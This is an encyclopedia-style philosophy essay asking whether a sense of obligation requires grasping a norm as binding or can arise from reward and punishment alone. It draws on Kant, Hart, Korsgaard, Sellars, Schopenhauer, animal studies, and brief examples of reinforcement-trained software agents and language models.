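# Does a sense of obligation require understanding a rule, or can reward and punishment produce it?

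## What the question asks

A sense of obligation is the experience or state of having to do something, whether or not one wants to. People have it about promises, debts, queues and table manners, and it can outweigh strong desires. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it consists of and how people acquire it. Some hold that a person must understand a norm (a standard that marks conduct as required, allowed or forbidden) and think it applies to them. Others attribute the sense of obligation entirely to reward and punishment, including the punishment of a bad conscience. The debate began in moral philosophy and now also draws on experiments with children and animals, and on work with artificial agents, which engineers can train with rewards alone.

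A dog lies within reach of a plate of meat and leaves it alone. Its owners have scolded it for stealing food and praised it for holding back. A three-year-old sits in front of a toy that her father has told her not to touch, and she keeps her hands in her lap. A software agent steers a simulated figure across a room towards an exit. Its programmers deduct five points each time the figure steps on a red square, and after thousands of attempts the figure walks round the square.

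In each scene, the forbidden act was possible and did not happen. Hardly anyone would conclude that the software agent feels it ought to keep off the red square, but many people would say something like this about the child. People disagree about the dog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), the philosopher Dorna Behdadi argues that pets which learn "the rules of the house" and respond to praise and anger may take part in a household's practices of holding one another responsible. Other philosophers reserve obligation for creatures that can step back from their own motives and judge them. The dispute is over what a sense of obligation requires beyond good behaviour.

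### Conforming to a rule and following one

Conforming to a rule means behaving as it requires, whatever the cause, so a man without a car conforms to his town's parking regulations. Following a rule means behaving as it requires because of the rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein drew this distinction, and Immanuel Kant had earlier drawn a similar one between acting from duty and acting merely in conformity with duty.

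Philosophers disagree about how much the word "because" implies. *Rules, Meaning and Intention* (Boghossian 2005) quotes and criticises the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that to follow a rule is to conform to it intentionally, out of one's beliefs and desires. Boghossian once agreed but later changed his mind. One of his reasons is that speakers seem to follow rules of grammar that nobody, not even linguists, has managed to state correctly. His main reason is that Pettit's view leads to a regress. Suppose someone intends to answer every email on receipt. To act on that intention, she must notice that she has just received an email and infer that she is to answer it now. The inference relies on a rule of logic (from "if A, then B" and "A", conclude "B"). If following that rule also required an intention, she would need a further inference to apply that intention, and so on without end.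 So at least some rule-following must happen without an intention to follow the rule.

That result keeps the question open for the dog and the child, neither of whom could say much about a rule. It also shows that acting "because of a rule" is ambiguous. The dog leaves the meat because of a rule in the sense that its owners had a rule about food and formed the dog's habit by scolding it when it broke that rule. The programmers' rule about the red square likewise explains what the simulated figure does. But in both cases the rule may have guided only the trainers. To say that the dog itself follows the rule is to say that the rule guides the dog.

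A person can follow a rule without feeling bound by it. A cook may weigh out 200 grams of flour because the recipe calls for that amount, but she feels no guilt if she decides to use 250. On the view that obligation requires understanding, she does not grasp the norm as binding, because she does not see it as a reason to act apart from the consequences of departing from it. Tomasello (2020), in *The moral psychology of obligation*, describes the feeling of being bound as "I don't want to, but I have to". He adds that people who fail to meet an obligation feel guilty, and that those they have let down tend to protest.

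Tomasello calls the force of obligation coercive, while Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, call the authority of norms noncoercive. The two claims are probably compatible. Tomasello is describing how obligation feels, as pressure against one's wishes. Schmidt and Rakoczy are contrasting norms with physical force. A norm moves people by giving them reasons and leaves them able to act otherwise, whereas someone pushed through a door by a crowd is not obeying a norm.

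### Sanctions, rewards and reinforcement

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), norms typically show up as regularities in behaviour that social pressure keeps in place. The pressure consists of sanctions, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether one complies. They range from a frown or gossip to ostracism and violence. Not every regularity reflects a norm. For example, people run for shelter when it rains, though no rule requires it.

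The question is hard to settle by observation, mainly because norms usually come with sanctions, so a person who complies has both the norm and the sanction as reasons to do so. Observing her alone does not separate the two, because people also have internal sanctions, the pleasant or painful feelings, such as guilt, that accompany complying with a norm or breaking it. The child alone with the toy may have nothing to fear from her father and still expect to feel bad.

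Sanctions can also maintain a pattern of behavior among animals that few people would credit with a sense of obligation. When Mormon crickets swarm, those that march eat those that do not. The philosopher Evan Westra and his colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, define social norms as patterns of conformity that a community maintains by social incentives, and they accept that the crickets' marching may qualify. On this definition, a norm can exist in a group whose members have no sense of obligation, so finding one among chimpanzees or ants does not yet show how the animals experience it.

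In psychology, a reward is any outcome that makes the act before it more likely to recur, and a punishment is any outcome that makes it less likely. A biscuit that doesn't change a dog's behaviour is not a reward in this sense. Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by a reward. In reinforcement learning, rewards and punishments raise or lower the learner's tendency to repeat an action in similar circumstances, by an amount that a short equation can describe. The learner doesn't need a statement of the rule. A dog learning to eat from its bowl and not from the table only has to tell a plate on the table from a bowl on the floor and change its tendencies in response to rewards and punishments.

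The software agent is a minimal example of such learning. Suppose it loses one point for each step, on top of the five points it loses for crossing the red square. If walking round the square takes four extra steps, an agent that has learned well will go round, because it loses four points that way instead of five. If the programmers move a wall so that the way round takes six extra steps, and let the agent go on learning, it will come to walk straight across. The deduction works like a fee for crossing the square. Many people who deny that reward and punishment can amount to obligation have this in mind, since someone who treats a fine as a fee for parking on the pavement does not seem to feel obliged to keep off it.

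A language model is a harder case. It is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and its developers usually train it in two stages. In the first stage, the program processes an enormous body of text and computes how probable each possible next word (strictly, each next piece of a word) is. The training procedure shifts the values slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. After many repetitions, the program can continue almost any text plausibly. In the second stage, the program produces answers, which are scored by people, by another program that imitates people's ratings, or by an automatic check such as whether a piece of computer code runs. The procedure then shifts the values to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This second stage is reinforcement learning, like the training of the red-square agent. That agent's training had no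 counterpart to the first stage, in which the language model learns from text full of sentences about promises, duties and what people owe each other. A language model can therefore give a competent account of a norm before it has received any reward for complying with it, but this does not establish whether it grasps the norm as binding.

### What "requires understanding" can mean

The claim that a sense of obligation requires understanding a rule can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often switch between them.

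The constitutive claim is that a state counts as a sense of obligation only if it includes a grasp of the norm as binding. The acquisition claim is that nobody could come to have a sense of obligation without first having some grasp of norms. The motivational claim is that when someone acts from obligation, her grasp of the norm is what moves her.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. The child might at first avoid the toy much as she avoids a hot stove, because touching it has led to unpleasantness. A year later, after many more scoldings and some conversation, she might think of the toy as her brother's and not hers to take. A defender of the constitutive claim can say that her sense of obligation dates from the later time, and can allow that she needed no grasp of norms to begin acquiring it. A taxpayer might know that she owes the money and feel the pull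 of owing it, but file her return only because she fears an audit. Her case is consistent with the constitutive claim, but it shows that having a sense of obligation is different from acting on it. Somebody might also hold that adults are mostly moved by their grasp of norms, yet allow that toddlers or dogs have a cruder sense of obligation without any such grasp.

Researchers on the psychology of norms already separate similar questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these as separate dimensions on which theories differ: how minds store information about norms, whether the mechanisms are inborn and specialised or general-purpose, and whether people comply for the sake of the norm or for what compliance brings. A theorist may combine the answers in almost any way. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) raises the constitutive issue in a practical form by asking whether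 individuals must represent a standard to count as normative agents, or whether conforming behaviour is enough.

The claims also require different kinds of evidence. Observations of how children learn bear on the claim about acquisition, and experiments that remove the reward or punishment bear on the claim about motivation. The constitutive claim is partly a decision about what to call a sense of obligation, so experiments alone can't settle it. But they can show whether the states people ordinarily call a sense of obligation occur with or without an understanding of the norm.

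### "Nothing but" reward and "produced by" reward

The opposing view can also be a claim about what obligation is or about what causes it. It could mean that the feeling of obligation is nothing but expected reward or feared punishment, or that a history of reward and punishment can produce that feeling. Rotella, Sparks and Barclay (2020) make the first kind of claim in the title of their comment on Tomasello, *Feelings of obligation are valuations of signaling-mediated social payoffs*. They equate the feeling with an estimate of what one stands to gain or lose socially through what one's conduct signals to others.

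In *A System of Logic*, his nineteenth-century book on scientific method, John Stuart Mill explained why showing that one thing causes another does not show that the two are identical. If the seven colours of the spectrum pass before the eye quickly enough, the viewer sees white. Mill wrote that the colours generate white, "but not that they actually are white". He thought that ideas which have often occurred together can fuse in the same way into something simple and new, and he called this process mental chemistry. The idea of an orange, by contrast, does consist of ideas of a colour, a shape, a taste and a smell, because anyone who attends to it can pick them out. Mill used introspection to tell the two kinds of case apart. Most psychologists today would trust introspection less than he did, but his distinction does not depend on it.

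Her father's scoldings may fully explain why the child now feels that she must not touch the toy, and the feeling may still contain no forecast of a scolding. One can therefore consistently accept the causal claim and reject the identity. Heyes comes close to this position. In the summary of her view by Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, norms result when people internalise one another's attempts to shape their behaviour by approval and disapproval, and then put them into words. Explicit reasoning about what one ought to do grows out of that talk. Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, reads her as saying that people share with rats a talent for learning from reward and that explicit normative reasoning is the special part. He doubts that the shared ability is as simple as she makes it. Schmidt and Rakoczy cite Heyes for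 the view that people acquire norms by general associative and reinforcement learning. That accurately describes half of her theory but omits the other half, in which children learn from other people how to reason about norms.

Even if feeling obliged were nothing but expecting punishment, it would not follow that reward and punishment produce the feeling. A newcomer who reads on a sign that an act carries a heavy fine expects a punishment she has never suffered or seen. On this view, she would feel obliged at once, with no history of reinforcement for that act.

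The answer to both halves of the original question could be yes, because a sense of obligation might require understanding a norm, and reward and punishment might be able to produce that understanding. The conflict is between the identity claim and the constitutive claim. A creature that expected punishment but understood no norm would have a sense of obligation according to the first claim but not the second.

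Mill also argued that proving the causal claim would require an experiment. One would have to take an act to which someone is indifferent, make the person associate it with something hateful, and see whether they come to condemn it morally. Finding that people associate every act they condemn with something hateful would show only that the two go together. Mill thought it extremely probable that the person would come to condemn the act, but admitted that nobody had yet done the experiment precisely enough.

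### Feeling obliged and having an obligation

The dispute is about the nature and origin of the feeling of obligation, which is separate from whether a person is in fact obliged. A man who has forgotten his promise to collect a friend from the station has an obligation but feels nothing. Tomasello notes that onlookers can judge someone to be under an obligation when the person does not think so. A woman whose parents taught her never to leave food on her plate may feel bound to finish a meal that is making her ill, though she has no obligation to finish it. The feeling is equally real when the norm behind it is foolish or cruel.

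A theory of why people ought to keep promises need not also explain what goes on in people who feel that they ought to. Kantian philosophers hold that the capacity to reflect on one's own motives gives moral obligation its authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, even if they are right, it is a further step to say that a creature without that capacity can have no moral psychology at all.

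### Why social norms belong in the dispute

The dispute covers rules of etiquette, games and dress as well as morality, because people can feel that they have to follow any of them. A guest, for example, may feel that she has to wait until everyone has food before eating. Many researchers also prefer to study norms in general because they disagree about what counts as moral.

Another advantage of social norms as evidence is that sympathy is less likely to explain why someone insists on them. Much of what people call moral behaviour could come from kindness, with no thought of a rule. In a 2015 experiment by Sato and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rats opened a door to let a distressed companion out of a compartment of water, and when they could choose between that and reaching food, they tended to free the companion first. Even if concern for the other rat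 moved them, that would not show whether a rat ever takes anything to be required. By contrast, a child who insists on an arbitrary rule about which piece moves first in a game has no victim to feel sorry for.

Moral rules may be different, however. Killen and Dahl (2020) argue in *The Moral Psychology of Obligation by Michael Tomasello* that a group's views do not determine its members' moral judgments, and that people apply those judgments to outsiders as well as to their own group. If so, a child could learn the rules of a game entirely from other people's approval and disapproval, while her conviction that hitting other children is wrong might have a different source.

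## Obligation as recognition of a binding rule

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version of the view that a sense of obligation requires grasping a rule as binding. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the same price as everybody else. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but he does it because honest dealing is good for business. Another example, which is harder to accept, is a man who helps those in need because he enjoys making people happy. Kant thinks the man deserves praise and encouragement but that his help has no moral worth, since he is only following an inclination that happens to agree with duty. If grief later takes away the man's sympathy and he still helps because he ought to, Kant thinks his help has moral worth for the first time.

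Many readers find this unfair to kind people, but they can accept that the examples isolate a distinct motive without agreeing that it alone has moral worth. The shopkeeper might cheat if it were profitable, and the kind man might stop helping once he stopped caring. The motive of duty does not depend on what a person wants. Kant explained the difference using two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative applies to people who want something, as in "pay your taxes if you want to stay out of prison", and someone who doesn't mind prison can disregard it. A categorical imperative applies regardless of what people want. For Kant, an "ought" that rests on reward or punishment is always hypothetical, so it cannot be what people have in mind when they think they simply must keep a promise.

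Kant also held that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. A stone falls according to the law of gravitation without having any idea of it. By contrast, the *Groundwork* describes a man who needs a loan and knows he cannot repay it. He wants to promise repayment anyway, but he "still has enough conscience to ask himself" whether this is permissible (quoted in Mihailov, 2015, *Does the Origin of Normativity Stem from the Internalization of Dominance Hierarchies?*). Kant's test is whether the man could will that everyone in his position act on the same policy. If everyone did, nobody would believe such promises, and the policy would no longer get anyone a loan. If the man sees this and therefore makes no promise, his idea of the rule is part of what stops him.

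Kant thought that obligation involves a feeling, which he called "respect". He thought it resembled both fear and inclination without being either. A child fears a beating because beatings hurt, whereas respect comes from recognising the moral law itself. On Kant's account, a borrower judges that a false promise is wrong and feels held back as a result. A learning theorist can reverse this order, so that the borrower feels held back because of what followed his past lies, and then puts that feeling into words as a judgment. Arthur Schopenhauer went further and denied that an "ought" means anything apart from threatened punishment or promised reward.

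### Stepping back from a motive

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, has turned Kant's idea into a claim about how human motivation differs from that of other animals. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she defines normative self-government as the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that one ought to do it. She says this concerns the form of a motive and not merely its content. A chimpanzee that comforts the loser of a fight may have a motive with admirable content, the other's relief. But the motive has the form Korsgaard describes only if the chimpanzee is moved by the thought that it ought to give comfort, and she believes nonrational animals have no such thoughts. In discussing Kant, she uses "obligation" for the "requiredness" of an act, which includes the power both to motivate and to bind.

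In Korsgaard's argument, a hungry animal attends to the food, and its desire moves it without becoming something it thinks about. Unlike the animal, a person can notice her desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. She cannot settle the question by pointing to the strength of the desire, because that is part of what she is asking about. Nor, Korsgaard thinks, can she settle it by citing someone else's command, since she can ask why she should obey. The questions stop only when she reaches a principle that she regards as her own. In *Treating People as Ends in Themselves*, an interview with 3:AM Magazine, Korsgaard credits Kant's theory of rational self-government with giving the only adequate account of why people have moral obligations.

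The principle need not be moral. Korsgaard allows that people may act as members of a family, an ethnic group or a nation, and each of these identities brings its own requirements. So her account can cover the dinner guest who waits to eat until the others have food, provided the guest cares about being the sort of person who waits.

One of Korsgaard's examples counts against the idea that obligation is a painful feeling. A lawyer's rich client has died, leaving his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will among his papers, valid but made without her help, that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She could destroy it without anyone knowing, and she would hate herself if she did. But as a follower of David Hume, she believes that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts usually do harm, and destroying this will would do good. She concludes that her self-reproach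 is no reason to preserve it. The feeling might still stop her, much as a fear of heights stops someone from crossing a safe bridge, but she would get rid of it if she could. Korsgaard calls this a normative failure, because the lawyer feels the internal sanction at full strength but no longer thinks it has any authority over her.

### The gunman and the conscript

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, reached a related conclusion about law without relying on Kant's theory of reason. His main opponent in *The Concept of Law* (1961) was the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* explains that Austin took legal rules to be threats and statements of legal obligation to be predictions that someone will carry out the threats. Hart answered with the example of a gunman who orders a man to hand over his money. If the man complies, one can truly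 say that he was obliged to, but hardly anyone would say that he had an obligation to. Austin could reply that people habitually obey a sovereign but not a gunman, but Hart thought that habitual obedience would only make the gunman's power larger and steadier.

The statement that the man was obliged to hand over the money is about his beliefs and motives. He believed he would be harmed if he refused, and he handed over the money to avoid that. If he had thought the gun was a toy and refused, the statement would be false. Whether someone has an obligation does not depend on his beliefs and motives in the same way.

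Hart made two arguments against treating obligation statements as predictions. In the first, a man has a duty to report for military service but has escaped abroad and has no chance of being caught. If "he has a duty" meant "he will probably suffer if he stays away", it would be a contradiction to say that he has a duty and is safe, which it plainly isn't. Austin had allowed that even a feeble chance of punishment was enough for an obligation, but this man faces no chance at all. Hart's second argument is that a judge who sentences a conscript for staying away cites his breach of duty as her reason for punishing him. If the breach were only a sign that punishment was coming, she would have given no reason for it.

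Hart's own account relies on what he called the internal point of view. An observer at a crossroads can learn that cars stop when the light turns red, just as he learns that dark clouds bring rain, but the drivers take the red light as a signal to stop. According to Shapiro, a person who takes the internal point of view on a rule intends to conform to it, criticises people who break it, using words such as "ought" and "wrong", and does not object when others do the same. Someone who looks at the law only to find out what will happen to him if he breaks it, whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called the "bad man", may conform just as closely without accepting the rule. Hart drew a similar contrast between rules and habits. A town may be in the habit of going to the cinema on Saturday, but nobody reproaches a neighbour for staying at home.

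Hart's account supports the Kantian view less than it may seem to. He said that taking the internal point of view is not a matter of feeling compelled, so he was not describing what obligation feels like. He also allowed people to accept a rule for almost any reason, including long-term self-interest or the wish to do as others do. As Shapiro notes, a judge might apply the law simply to collect her salary. Such a judge uses the law as a standard and criticises those who break it, but she ultimately keeps doing so for a reward. She accepts the law in Hart's sense, but she may not grasp it as binding, since that would mean treating it as a reason apart from consequences.

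Sanctions also have a place in Hart's theory. He thinks rules impose obligations, rather than merely guide conduct, when people consider them important for social life, back them with serious social pressure, and expect them to conflict with what individuals want. *Hart’s Criticisms of Austin and the Realists*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, accepts Hart's distinction but leaves open whether legal rules work mainly through people who take the internal point of view. Perhaps most people follow the law because of what the state will do to them if they don't. The gunman example cannot show how common that motive is.

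### Aversion and prohibition

The philosopher Richard Joyce made a similar point about dislike in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagines a community of friendly, loving people who have no wish to kill or steal, and argues that this description does not imply that they think killing is wrong. They have an inhibition, in that they are unwilling to kill, but someone who judges that killing is prohibited thinks that people must not kill even if they want to, and that anyone who does deserves some kind of punishment.

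People may avoid a food because they dislike it or because they believe a rule forbids it. A man who hates liver never eats it but sees nothing wrong with eating it. An observant Muslim may love the smell of bacon and still believe that she must not eat it. If the man came to like liver, he would have no reason left to avoid it, but the woman's tastes don't affect whether she may eat bacon.

The distinction creates a problem for attempts to derive moral rules from instinct. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, uses the taboo on sibling incest as a case study of whether moral norms are rooted in instincts. People who grow up together from early childhood usually find the thought of sex with one another repellent. This aversion explains why a woman avoids sex with her own brother, but it does not by itself explain why she condemns incest between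 siblings she has never met. Even if she imagines herself in their place and feels disgust, the disgust does not account for her condemnation, because people can be disgusted by what someone else eats without thinking that he ought not to eat it.

### The argument in premises

The case that a sense of obligation requires grasping a norm as binding can run as follows:

1. To feel obliged to do something is to take it to be required of one, whether or not one wants to do it.
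2. One can expect harm for failing to do something, or be averse to failing to do it, without taking it to be required. The gunman's victim expects harm, and Joyce's peaceful people are averse to killing.
3. One can take something to be required without expecting punishment. The conscript may be safe abroad and still think that he ought to go back.
4. So the feeling of obligation is neither an expectation of punishment nor an aversion.
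5. To take something to be required is to apply a norm to it and to treat the norm as a reason apart from what happens if one breaks it.
6. Therefore, nobody can feel obliged without grasping a norm as binding.

Premises 2 and 3 work well against accounts that appeal only to outward punishment, but less well against those that appeal to internal sanctions. A man who tricks the gunman and keeps his money expects no guilt afterwards, while the conscript may expect a great deal. If feeling obliged consists in expecting guilt, this explains why the conscript may feel obliged and the other man does not. A Kantian can reply that guilt involves the thought that one has done wrong, so the explanation presupposes what it is supposed to explain. This is true of guilt as most people understand the word, but a learning theorist can avoid the word and say that the conscript has a learned dread of staying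 away, and that the thought of wrongdoing comes later or not at all.

The lawyer who would destroy the will is a better case for the Kantian, because her dread is intact and she no longer believes that she must preserve the document. But it is doubtful that she has stopped feeling obliged. The woman whose parents taught her never to leave food on her plate may decide that the rule is silly and still be uneasy about leaving half a potato. She might well say that she still feels she has to finish it. Fear can outlast belief in the same way. A passenger who is sure that her plane is safe can still be terrified by the thought of a crash. The woman's unease may likewise include the thought that leaving food is forbidden, although she no longer believes that it is. If so, premise 5 is too strong, because the feeling may require that a person have the idea of a prohibition, but not that she endorse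 it.

The argument also leaves open how much a creature must understand to grasp a norm. Joyce requires the concept of a prohibition, and Hart requires a readiness to use the rule as a guide and a ground for criticism. Korsgaard requires the ability to step back from any motive and assess it, which none of the six premises mentions. Philosophers often defend this stronger condition by saying that a creature unable to examine its motives has no control over them, and that it makes no sense to say it ought to resist what it cannot control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Mark Rowlands. Suppose a woman examines her anger and judges that she should not act on it. Her judgment is another mental state, so one can ask what gives her control over that. If nothing further is needed, it is unclear why she needed the judgment to control her anger. Rowlands's reply is strong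 against the claim that reflection creates control, but it doesn't address the weaker claim that reflection gives a person more considerations to act on.

### Children, animals and unreflective adults

Critics of the Kantian view most often object that it over-intellectualises morality. Korsgaard's condition seems to exclude young children, people with severe cognitive disabilities, and perhaps many ordinary adults. People who run into burning houses to save strangers often say they did not stop to think, and others praise them for it.

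Korsgaard can answer the point about rescuers fairly easily. She requires a capacity to reflect, which a person can have without always using it. A rescuer who acted at once can usually say afterwards why she went in, and she could have held back if she had seen a reason to. Hart can answer it even more easily, because he allowed that people may accept a rule out of an unreflecting, inherited attitude. A four-year-old who tells another child that he isn't allowed to take two biscuits already does some of what Hart describes.

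Toddlers and animals are harder cases for the view that a sense of obligation requires recognizing a binding rule. One response is that the view rightly excludes them. Levy, in *What Makes Us Moral?*, describes morality as binding on everyone who can assess and control their own actions, and notes that people excuse other animals and very young children because they cannot understand or obey its demands. But this excuse is only about blame, and a toddler could be too young to blame yet still feel that she must not do something.

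Another response is to define normativity less demandingly. The primatologist Frans de Waal (2013) defines it as adherence to an ideal or standard, and argues that primates display it when they make up after fights, protest against unequal shares or break up fights between others. In his view, they are correcting departures from an ideal state of their group. But a thermostat also corrects departures from a set temperature. De Waal needs to show that the animals themselves treat harmony as a standard, rather than wanting it or disliking conflict, a distinction Joyce insists on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes de Waal himself as reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being, because he sees little evidence that animals judge conduct that does not affect them directly.

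Korsgaard puts some animals closer to having a sense of obligation than her definition suggests. According to Mihailov, she thinks dominance among social animals looks a lot like authority. A low-ranking animal gives way to a superior that has made no threat, and the ranking may go unchallenged for a long time. She also thinks that a well-trained dog obeys because it recognises a relationship in which it is supposed to follow orders, and that fear has little to do with it. She speculates that human self-government began when our ancestors turned this kind of dominance on their own instincts.

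Mihailov argues that fear explains the animals' restraint well enough. Young male macaques learn their rank through severe punishment, often when they approach females, and after one or two punishments they retreat at a glance. He also describes an experiment by Coe and Rosenblum (1984) with macaques and other primates. When the experimenters kept the dominant male in a transparent box from which he could see the group, the low-ranking males stayed away from the females. When the experimenters removed him, the low-ranking males immediately approached the females and mated. When he returned, they bared their teeth at him in submission. Coe and Rosenblum suggested that the males implicitly recognised that they had broken a social code, but Mihailov points out that they may have been trying to avoid a beating.

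The experiment counts against Korsgaard's reading, though not decisively. If the low-ranking males had felt bound by the order of rank, they would probably have hesitated at least a little once the dominant male had gone, and Mihailov reports no hesitation. But people also break rules they accept when the enforcer leaves. The males' restraint in front of the boxed male is no evidence that they were considering anything besides how he might react, because he could see everything and might get out.

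### Justifying morality and explaining the feeling

Another objection is that Kantians confuse justifying moral demands with explaining why people feel them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this objection by distinguishing moral theory from commonsense morality, meaning the convictions such as "murder is bad" that theorists try to explain. People could have those convictions without having the capacities that philosophers appeal to in defending them.

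Korsgaard would deny that the projects are separate. She thinks that a person who wonders whether she has to keep a burdensome promise is asking for a justification, and that the answer must be able to motivate her. So whatever makes the act required must also be able to motivate her to do it. This is persuasive for a person who is asking that question. But most people who feel bound by a promise never ask it, and Korsgaard gives no independent reason to think that people feel bound only once they do.

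The objection does not apply to Hart. According to Shapiro, Hart was trying to explain how people who live under rules can make sense of what they say and do, and he offered no theory of why the rules give anyone a good reason to obey. A member of a criminal gang can take the internal point of view on its code of silence, however bad the code is. Hart is therefore a better starting point than Kant for defending the psychological claim that a sense of obligation requires understanding a rule.

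### Sellars's regress

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made rules central to his theory of language, and he also saw that they can make learning a language look impossible. Suppose that learning a language means learning to obey its rules, and that obeying a rule requires understanding it. The rules for using the word "red" are sentences about that word, so to understand them a child would already need a language for talking about words. That language has rules too, so she would need a further language to learn it, and so on. Sellars's regress concerns how anyone could acquire a first rule, whereas Boghossian's, described earlier, concerns what it takes to apply a rule one has already adopted.

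If a child had to understand the rule that people must keep promises before she could learn to keep them, she would already have to understand "must". But she learns to use that word from other people, who correct her when she gets it wrong.

Sellars escaped the regress by distinguishing two sorts of rule. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, explains that rules of action state what someone ought to do, and that a person follows them by acting because of the rule. Rules of criticism state how something ought to be. They can apply to things that cannot act ("Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour") and to states that are not actions ("one ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved"). A learner, like a clock, can satisfy a rule of criticism without understanding it, because someone else has made sure that the learner behaves correctly.

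*Meaning as Functional Classification* (Sellars, 1974) defines pattern-governed behaviour as behaviour that shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce the pattern and weakened the tendency to depart from it. Nobody has to intend the pattern. Sellars compares it with the dances bees use to tell one another where food is, which natural selection shaped. With children, trainers do the selecting. They reason that because children ought to behave in a certain way, they themselves ought to do whatever is likely to bring this about. At first, a child makes noises that merely sound like words. Her parents know the rules for using the words, and she conforms to those rules without grasping them. Only later can she criticise other speakers and herself, and then she can train herself.

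The two stages overlap more than this suggests. Sellars warns that a learner fumbles with all the layers of language at once, rather than completing one before starting the next. So a toddler learning to leave her brother's toy alone is also picking up "his", "mustn't" and "naughty", and she may begin to correct her brother before she can reliably control herself.

Pattern-governed behaviour continues after a person comes to understand rules. Sellars imagines two men who move from "all men are mortal" to "no non-mortals are men". Jones draws the conclusion directly. Smith reasons that he is entitled to state the first sentence and that this entitles him to state the second, so he states it. Sellars says that only Jones is inferring one from the other, while Smith is reasoning about what he may say. Even a mature speaker's inferences are therefore still trained responses, made without following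 an instruction. Similarly, a person who has promised to meet a friend at six and gets up to leave at half past five need not consult a rule about promises, although she could state one if the friend accused her of being late.

If Sellars is right and his account carries over from language to conduct, a learner can begin with reinforcement alone. The acquisition claim, that nobody could come to have a sense of obligation without first having some grasp of norms, would then be false. Reinforcement may also shape what the learner feels. Parents think that children ought to feel bad about hitting, so a rule of criticism covers the feeling too, and parents can encourage it long before the child understands why it is appropriate.

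Sellars's account still needs a trainer. A child may learn to avoid a hot stove and her brother's toy by much the same process, but only the second lesson happened because somebody thought she ought to behave that way. On this account, the agent that walks round the red square also shows pattern-governed behaviour, since its programmers had a rule in mind, but it never reaches the stage of criticising itself or anyone else. A learning theorist may ask why the trainer should matter, since the two habits differ in their history and, at the first stage, may feel no different to the child. Sellars can answer that she does not yet have a full sense of obligation at that stage. This is a reasonable use of the term, but it does not settle what changes in her later.

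His account of the later stage is also incomplete. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains the rule-governed moves and transitions on which his theory of meaning depends. Sellars does offer at least a sketch for moral language. Klemick, in *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism*, reads him as treating "ought" statements as expressions of collective intentions, which come from a shared commitment to the general welfare. In Sellars's theory, people who have learned to say "I will raise my hand" sincerely have also acquired a tendency to raise it. If "we ought to keep our promises" expresses an intention in the same way, then a child who has fully learned to say it has acquired some tendency to keep promises, without needing a separate reward for obeying once she understood.

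Sellars thought that children learn to talk about and criticise what they say in the same way that they learn the rest of language. If he was right, training by reward and correction can teach someone to understand a norm as well as conform to it. A Kantian could still insist that the trainers must already understand the norm. But then someone must have come to understand it without such a trainer. The comparison with bees does not explain how, because selection gave bees a pattern of behaviour but no idea that they ought to follow it.

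## Obligation as fear, hope of reward or liking

Schopenhauer thought that Kant had taken the language of duty from the Ten Commandments and left out the God whose threats gave it force. In *The Basis of Morality* (1840; English translation 1903), he wrote that obligation derives "all sense and meaning" from threatened punishment or promised reward. On this view, when someone says she must keep a promise whatever the consequences, the word "must" has lost its meaning. Others agreed that the sense of obligation is made up of ordinary feelings, but instead of fear and hope they proposed the pain of a bad conscience, or liking for a person or an outcome.

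### Threats and promises

Schopenhauer gave little argument for his claim about meaning. He quoted John Locke, who thought it pointless to set a rule for free agents without attaching some good or evil to it. That explains why lawmakers want penalties, but a pointless rule still has a meaning. Puryear, in *Schopenhauer’s Rejection of the Moral Ought*, supplies the missing steps, which run roughly as follows:

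1. If an ought binds people, something must give it that force.
2. Only a motive imposed from outside can bind a person's will, just as only an outside constraint can bind her body.
3. An ought that binds everyone needs an outside motive that works on everyone. Love of others is not enough, because some people love nobody, but everyone has self-interest.
4. So an ought can bind everyone only by a threat of punishment to each person who disobeys.
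5. An unconditional ought would bind everyone without depending on a threat.
6. So there can be no unconditional ought.

Puryear limits the claim to oughts that bind. People ought to brush their teeth because neglected teeth decay, but nobody threatens them with decay to make them brush. He also recommends dropping rewards from the account of obligation, as Austin did. An offer of a thousand pounds may tempt a shy man to sing in public, but he would hardly say he was obliged to. If he is already counting on the money, he may dread losing it, but then his motive is closer to fear than to hope.

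Schopenhauer also concluded, and Puryear agrees, that an ought that works only through self-interest cannot be a moral ought. Someone who obeys to escape punishment acts from self-interest, and Schopenhauer agreed with Kant that self-interested acts have no moral worth. Puryear finds this more damaging than Schopenhauer's other objections. Schopenhauer accused Kant of merely assuming that there is a moral law, but Kant later argued for one. Schopenhauer also said that a moral ought needs a divine lawgiver, which is no objection to people who believe in one. They can even say that God's commands bind people regardless of what they want, although the commands depend on a threat. Someone might be glad to lose her job, but the threat here is the loss of all happiness for ever, which nobody could want as a means to something better.

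The argument about moral worth makes Schopenhauer hard to cite in support of the view that fear explains conscience. He based morality on compassion and wanted to remove obligation from it, so he did not need to show that conscientious people are afraid.

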